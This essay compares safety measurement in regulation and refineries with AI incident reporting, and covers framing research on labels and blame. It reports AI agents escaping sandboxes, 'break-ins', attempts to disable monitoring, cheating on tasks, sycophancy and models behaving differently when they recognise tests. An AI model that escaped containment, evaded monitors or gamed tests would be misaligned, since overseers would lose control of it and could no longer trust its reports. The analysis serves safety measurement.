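Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and scientists have argued for decades about whether the small amounts people swallow are harmful. Part of the argument is about which studies regulators should trust.

In the late 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced rules called *good laboratory practice* after discovering that some commercial laboratories had faked or mishandled safety tests. The rules include requirements for written procedures, equipment checks and record-keeping. The FDA's 2008 draft assessment of bisphenol A (BPA) concluded that the chemical was safe at the levels in food. The assessment relied mainly on two large industry-funded animal studies that followed the rules, and gave much less weight to many academic studies that had reported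 effects at low doses.

Academic critics, including the biologist Frederick vom Saal, objected that compliance with good laboratory practice shows that a laboratory kept proper records, not that it chose a sensitive test. A laboratory can follow every rule and still use a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, or weigh organs when the likely harm is to behaviour. A panel of the FDA's scientific advisers also criticised the agency for excluding so many other studies.

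The FDA also had sound reasons for its preference. Many of the academic studies were small, and some injected animals with BPA, although people mostly consume it in food. A regulator risks false alarms if it accepts every published result and false reassurance if it accepts only large standard tests. The original rules were also a response to fraud by companies' own contractors, so abandoning them could have helped industry more than its critics.

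US government agencies then tried to settle the matter by giving academic laboratories animals and tissue from the same programme as a large study that followed the rules. The FDA thought the main study supported BPA's safety at current exposures, while several of the academic researchers thought the programme had found harm even at the lowest dose. In 2023, after considering a much wider range of studies, the European Food Safety Authority set a safe daily intake 20,000 times lower than its previous one. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the authority's methods.

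AI companies face a similar choice when they decide which evidence of misbehaviour to accept. OpenAI, for example, reserved its safety bounty's top reward for consistently reproducible faults.

### Loss of containment in AI

The rate of rude or false answers from a chatbot could mislead a company much as BP's injury rate did. Suppose a model gives 10,000 false answers in a million tasks and tries to disable its monitoring once. An update halves the false answers to 5,000 but increases the attempts to disable monitoring to ten. If the company adds all failures together, the model's failure rate falls from 1.0001% to 0.5010%, and the company will probably announce that the model is safer.

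A company could avoid this particular mistake by reporting the two figures separately, as companies with tests for loss of control can already do. An AI developer might also learn more from minor failures than BP could from falls, because the same training shapes all of a model's behaviour, whereas a wet floor doesn't corrode a pipe. Before its models' 2026 break-ins, Anthropic had seen milder forms of the reasoning behind them. Cheating on small tasks or ignoring small restrictions may therefore be a useful warning sign, and is much more likely to be one than rudeness, though it is uncertain how well such behaviour predicts anything worse.

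The closest AI equivalent of a refinery's loss of containment is an agent that gets outside the limits its developer set. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs gave an agent the chance to escape. Eighty escapes would be alarming if there were a thousand such runs, but might be evidence of good containment if there were a hundred million.

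A company could organise such figures using the tiers in API 754. The attack on Hugging Face would be Tier 1, and the case of an agent that left its sandbox and posted harmlessly on GitHub would be Tier 2. An escape attempt that the sandbox blocked would be Tier 3, and the share of agent runs under working monitoring would be a Tier 4 measure. Anthropic's check of an existing monitor against the Mythos 5 transcript resembled a Tier 4 measurement.

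AI developers have not agreed on a version of this system. The logs of misbehaviour that METR has proposed and the monitoring that OpenAI asked California to require would provide much of the data for Tier 3, but the figures would be comparable only if companies also agreed on what to count. The oil industry took several years to reach such an agreement and lost the union's support in the process.

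Refineries also have a large advantage because engineers understand the physics of the hazard. They know how much liquid a tower holds and roughly what happens when fuel vapour meets a flame, so the API can set thresholds by substance. An outdoor leak reaches Tier 1 if it releases 500 kilograms of a flammable gas within an hour, or 5 kilograms of the chemicals most poisonous to breathe. Nobody has a comparable scale for deciding how many escapes by a weak model are as serious as one by a strong model, and the answer may change with every new model.

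Models can sometimes recognise tests, so a low count of blocked escapes could mean that a model rarely tries to escape, or that it tries only when it expects to succeed.

AI developers do have some advantages over the chemical industry. Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's break-in many times, while BP couldn't rerun its startup to see how often it ended in an explosion. An AI company can also collect millions of transcripts, so it may have enough near misses for useful statistics long before a refinery would.

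### Known and unknown risks

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five AI safety frameworks that were current in early 2025 and compare them with practice in the petroleum industry. The three writers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, but they don't speak for MIRI as a whole.

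They explain that oil companies often distinguish "Unknown" risks from "Known" ones. An Unknown risk is one the organisation didn't expect, even if one of its employees did. A Known risk is one it has documented and either formally accepted or made a plan to reduce. Companies investigate accidents and near misses to move risks from the first group to the second. In their view, the AI frameworks deal mainly with dangers that companies can already describe, and make little allowance for important ones they may have missed.

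They compare the problem to crossing a minefield. A company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They credit the frameworks with some effort at the first task and some companies with progress on the second, but find almost nothing about the third. They also object that none of the five companies estimated the total risk it was creating, the chance that its tests would miss a dangerous ability, or how much risk it would accept after taking precautions.

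OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to search continually for "unknown-unknowns". Collman and colleagues welcome this but consider it insufficient, because a model might cause harm before anyone identified the new danger. The remedy would be a safety margin that doesn't depend on identifying the danger first, such as stopping development when the remaining uncertainty is too large.

Their demand for numbers is harder to meet than the comparison with mature industries suggests. They want companies to publish estimates, even ones that are partly guesses, so that others can criticise them. That would expose hidden assumptions, but a precise-looking probability with little evidence behind it could also reassure people, as the tar ratings did. API 754 doesn't solve this problem for refineries either, since it covers counting events and checking safeguards, not estimating the chance of a disaster.

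Collman and colleagues also suspect that competition leads AI companies to avoid honest estimates, because a high number would frighten investors and lawmakers. They admit they can only guess how much of the gap comes from this and how much from honest mistakes or habit. They believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, which makes almost any framework look inadequate to them, but their criticism of the missing estimates doesn't depend on that belief.

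The open drum at BP's Texas City refinery complicates their account of the oil industry, because by their definitions it was a Known risk long before the explosion there killed anyone. OSHA had called a similar drum at the refinery unsafe in 1992, then withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. In the years before the explosion, the drum involved had eight serious releases of flammable material, and BP's staff investigated only two of them as safety incidents. An AI company could similarly document a danger and make someone responsible for it, yet still decide to delay fixing it.

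## Do the labels cause the gaps in measurement?

AI companies often measure what their names for harms suggest they would, but that doesn't prove the names are the cause. Court records present the same difficulty. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) looked at trials between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The court convicted in 77% of cases where the record contained "burned it", compared with 57% where it contained "it burned". The wording may have swayed the court, but people may also have said "burned it" more often about defendants who really had burned something.

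Similarly, if a company calls an escape a containment failure and then tests its containment, the wording may have led to the test. Or the containment may really have failed, which would explain both.

### Wording and blame

Experiments can separate these possibilities because the researcher decides who reads which wording. Fausey and Boroditsky gave 236 Stanford students a story about a restaurant fire. In one version Mrs. Smith "had ignited the napkin", and in the other "the napkin had ignited". On average, students who read the first version thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, while those who read the second thought she should pay $689. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) reports the same result in English. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment.

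In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs. Smith. The wording still changed the average payment by about $153, but the panel's verdict had a much larger effect, raising the average from $426 when it assigned her little blame to $974 when it assigned her a lot. This fits the earlier guess that calling something an accident excuses people less where an institution exists to investigate accidents.

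People also choose words that fit what they already believe. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use verbs that named someone as the cause. This could explain some of the pattern at the Old Bailey.

*Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) tested the wording of reports about pedestrians hit by cars. Focusing the text on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%, according to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists. In a similar experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, the pedestrian's share of responsibility fell only from 48.9% to 44.4%.

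By contrast, connecting the crash to others like it increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds. This finding is probably more relevant to AI, because news of other crashes adds information rather than just rephrasing the same facts. *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), an op-ed by the same researchers, advised journalists who mention that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk to check whether there was one to use. A company's claim of "misuse" deserves a similar check of whether the product gave the user a safe way to do the job.

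### Crime as a beast or a virus

Blame is only indirectly related to measurement. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) is closer to the question of what people choose to investigate. In the study, 485 students read a report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. They all saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% in the virus group. Only 3% of the students cited the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

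In another experiment, 178 people chose one of four subjects to investigate before they recommended anything. In the beast group, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% in the virus group. The rest chose schools or the economy. Of these experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that a name can influence what evidence people look for. The metaphor had no effect on what people chose to investigate when the researchers moved it from the beginning of the report to the end.

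Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, failed to reproduce the metaphors' effect on which remedies people preferred. They ran four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". Readers ranked five policies in about the same way whichever version they had read. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading any of the versions.

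Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the result depended on how researchers classified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated these programmes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 by 2014. The table shows how this change affects the combined results from their new experiment and part of Steen and colleagues' largest one, 876 people in all.

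| Neighbourhood watch counts as | Beast readers who chose enforcement | Virus readers who chose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Reform | 34% | 30% |

The newer ratings are a good reason to classify the programmes as reform, but the finding is fragile because relabelling that one answer reverses the apparent effect of the metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran a cleaner experiment with 521 people and only two policies. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 61.0% preferred police patrols to school reform, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor, a gap less than half the size of the original. In 2011 they had reported that the metaphor mattered more than political party, but this time the gap between Republicans and Democrats was nearly three times as large as the metaphor's effect. A single word may likewise have little effect on engineers with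 firm views about AI risk. The finding most relevant to AI testing, about what people chose to investigate, is one of the least tested, because neither the failed replication nor the reply repeated that experiment.

### Do people excuse a side effect?

Knobe (2003) found that people judged a harmful by-product harshly, which is evidence against the idea that the term "side effect" makes harm sound forgivable. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Across this experiment and a similar one about soldiers, participants' ratings out of 6 averaged 4.8 for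 blame and 1.4 for praise.

FORRT's catalogue entry for *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two successful replications of the Knobe effect, one of which found a larger effect than the original. Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students who read more varied stories, so it may depend on the culture or the scenario.

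A company that calls a harm a side effect of a useful product may therefore attract more blame, because the term can imply that the company foresaw the harm and went ahead anyway. But Knobe's stories never used the words "side effect", and the chairman in them said outright that he didn't care about the harm. A company that expressed regret and described its precautions might be blamed less. People who think a harm was intentional may also demand punishment without asking for a test.

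### From readers to companies

Wording affects moral judgement on average, though perhaps less than the published studies suggest. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, on positive and negative wording, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that gave different people different wordings, the average effect was moderate, at half a standard deviation. They also found signs of publication bias, which can inflate an average because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

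Experiments about AI have mostly measured worry, as Hoes and Gilardi's did, or blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described fatal crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both did, people blamed the human more. The study varied the facts and not the wording, but its result suggests that people may readily accept the label "misuse" whenever a person and an AI system have both made mistakes.

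None of the participants in these experiments had to run a test or pay for one. In a company, a label can also affect measurement by triggering a rule, which engineers have to follow even if they disagree with the category. For example, the possible Critical rating led to stricter monitoring for Astra, and OpenAI's bounties pay more for some kinds of fault than for others. Labels could therefore have a large effect on testing even if their wording had no psychological effect on engineers. In that case, rewriting the rules would help more than choosing better words.

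### Five other explanations

If the labels cause the gaps, a company that renames a harm should end up with different tests, even if nothing else changes. Other explanations for the gaps make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts that framing does not |
|---|---|
| Some harms are easier to test | Coverage improves when someone invents a practical test, even if the name stays the same |
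| Some harms are more severe | Companies with different vocabularies all spend the most on the harms that could kill the most people |
| Laws and investors ask for particular numbers | Coverage changes when a legal duty begins, and one company reports different harms to different audiences |
| Secrecy hides tests that exist | The gaps shrink when outsiders see a company's private records |
| Measurement comes first | Research on a harm begins before the company creates a category for it |

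Ease of testing explains much of what gets measured. Public tests of self-replication appeared once researchers gave agents tools and a computer, without any company having to relabel the risk first. OpenAI left nuclear weapons off its list of tracked risks because it lacked access to classified expertise. But difficulty doesn't explain why OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a sycophancy test, since it was able to add one afterwards. Difficulty also depends partly on earlier choices, because tests get easier after years of work. If people chose which tests to work on based on an old label, the effect of that framing would now look like a purely technical obstacle.

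OpenAI's large bounty for breaking its biology safeguards is what one would expect if companies tested more thoroughly for more severe risks. Loss of control fits this explanation badly, because Anthropic treats misalignment as a possible cause of catastrophe, yet METR thought the company's evidence was too weak to rule it out.

Legal demand is probably the best supported of the five explanations. OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on its list in a document written to satisfy the EU's code of practice, and companies' securities filings mostly cover AI harms that could cost investors money. But companies also help shape the laws. California legislators narrowed SB 53 after objections from its opponents, who included OpenAI. A company's framing could influence a legal definition, which would then influence every company's tests.

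Companies keep some tests secret. If secrecy explained most of the gap in measurement, outsiders who saw the private evidence would usually be reassured. After METR saw such evidence from Anthropic, it had a lower opinion of the company's monitoring, though this was only one review of one company.

Measurement came before the label in some cases, including Google's manipulation category and Anthropic's relabeling of its models' break-ins. OpenAI's measurability condition also partly requires this order.

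### Why engineers need labels

Engineers need labels because they have to identify a cause and assign the work before they can fix anything. After the clinic's agent deleted its records, a report labeled only "records lost" would be neutral, but the clinic, the vendor and the model company could each wait for one of the others to act. If the label were "faulty confirmation step", the vendor's engineers would know to start work that night. Labels also make counting possible. Refineries couldn't compare their leaks until the oil industry agreed on what counted as a Tier 1 event.

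A label can also change people's behaviour for good reasons. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. An engineer who repeats one job after hearing "bug" but runs a thousand simulations after hearing "misalignment" has responded sensibly to both words. To find a bias, a study would therefore have to show that labels change how people test, and also that the label was wrong or made people stop looking too soon.

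This defence works best for labels that people can revise. A company could give one incident several labels, each with its own owner and test, and mark them all as provisional until somebody has checked the cause. This would take more work, and one person would still have to be responsible for the whole incident, because the owners could easily each leave it to the others.

### Do academics leave similar gaps?

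If companies' wording were the main cause of the gaps, researchers with no product to defend should cover AI harms more evenly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Words about racial disparity, facial recognition and the inability to challenge automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and technical bugs appeared almost only in the safety papers. The same field therefore uses both "bug" and "catastrophe", so the two words don't belong to rival camps, at least in research.

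Researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. They also scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the check wasn't fully independent. Still, the errors would have to be very large to reverse such a lopsided result.

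A paper can reasonably ignore another field. One on facial recognition, for example, doesn't need to discuss self-replication. Neglected work between the fields is a greater concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 59 papers as seriously trying to connect the two fields. None of these dealt with making AI systems robust against attack, though 20% of the low-scoring papers did.

They also found signs that naming a harm doesn't lead researchers to build methods for dealing with it. Of the papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, 42–50% raised discrimination and toxic content, compared with 35% of the rest. But 18–25% of them worked on fairness methods, compared with 30% of the rest. These differences weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, they are evidence against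 the idea that labels lead directly to tests.

Academics are an imperfect comparison group because many have the kind of financial ties to technology companies that Abdalla and Abdalla documented. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study funding, and they drew some of their safety papers from 35 research labs and individual researchers. One of the two also works at Google DeepMind. The gaps in academic work suggest that training, conferences and habit can divide a subject without any corporate strategy. But "ethics" and "safety" are also labels, and a student who joins one field may never learn the tests used in the other.

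### Studies that could settle the question

A researcher could follow a company's tests before and after it renames a category, and compare them with its tests for a harm whose name stayed the same. If $R$ is the number of tests for the renamed harm and $C$ the number for the comparison harm, the estimated effect of the new name is

$$(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

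Suppose tests for the renamed harm rise from 10 to 18 while tests for the other harm rise from 10 to 15. The estimated effect of the new name is three extra tests, not eight, because testing was growing anyway. This assumes that the two kinds of test would have grown by the same amount without the new name, so the researcher should check that they were growing by the same amount before the change.

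OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion as a risk category in April 2025 is a possible test case. A researcher could count the persuasion tests in its system cards before and after that date and use cyberattack tests as the comparison. But OpenAI also changed its rules for persuasion at the same time, so the count would show the combined effect of both changes. To isolate the effect of the label, the researcher would need a company that changed its wording but not its rules.

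Blind reviewers could help show whether companies choose unusually mild labels. They would read incident records with the company's name and its own classification removed, and classify each incident independently. Thibodeau and Boroditsky used two blind coders for their students' answers, and the coders agreed well (Cohen's $\kappa$ = 0.75). The reviewers should also rate severity, because otherwise a company that called its trivial failures bugs and tested them lightly would look biased for a sensible choice.

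A version of this method would suit Anthropic's break-ins. One group of reviewers would see only the facts Anthropic had in July, and another would see everything it knew by September. If only the second group chose the label "misalignment", the new evidence would explain the change of label. If the first group chose it too, Anthropic's original description was probably too mild. Reviewers who didn't already know the story would be needed, and they may be hard to find after so much publicity.

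A randomised experiment could test the effect of the word itself. Engineers would all read the same incident, with "bug" in half the copies and "misalignment" in the rest, and then divide 100 hours among possible tests. Finding enough engineers would be difficult. A simple yes-or-no version would need about 210 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first beast and virus experiment, and about 1,300 for an effect as small as the one in the 2015 experiment. Giving each engineer several incidents would reduce these numbers.

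Companies could also run a trial on their own minor incidents. Staff would fill in one of two randomly chosen forms, one asking for a category first and the other asking for the facts first. After 90 days, an outside evaluator would count the tests that each form led to. The order might well matter, because the crime metaphor affected what people investigated only when it came at the start. Serious incidents should stay out of the trial, because a company ought to investigate those thoroughly whichever form it uses.
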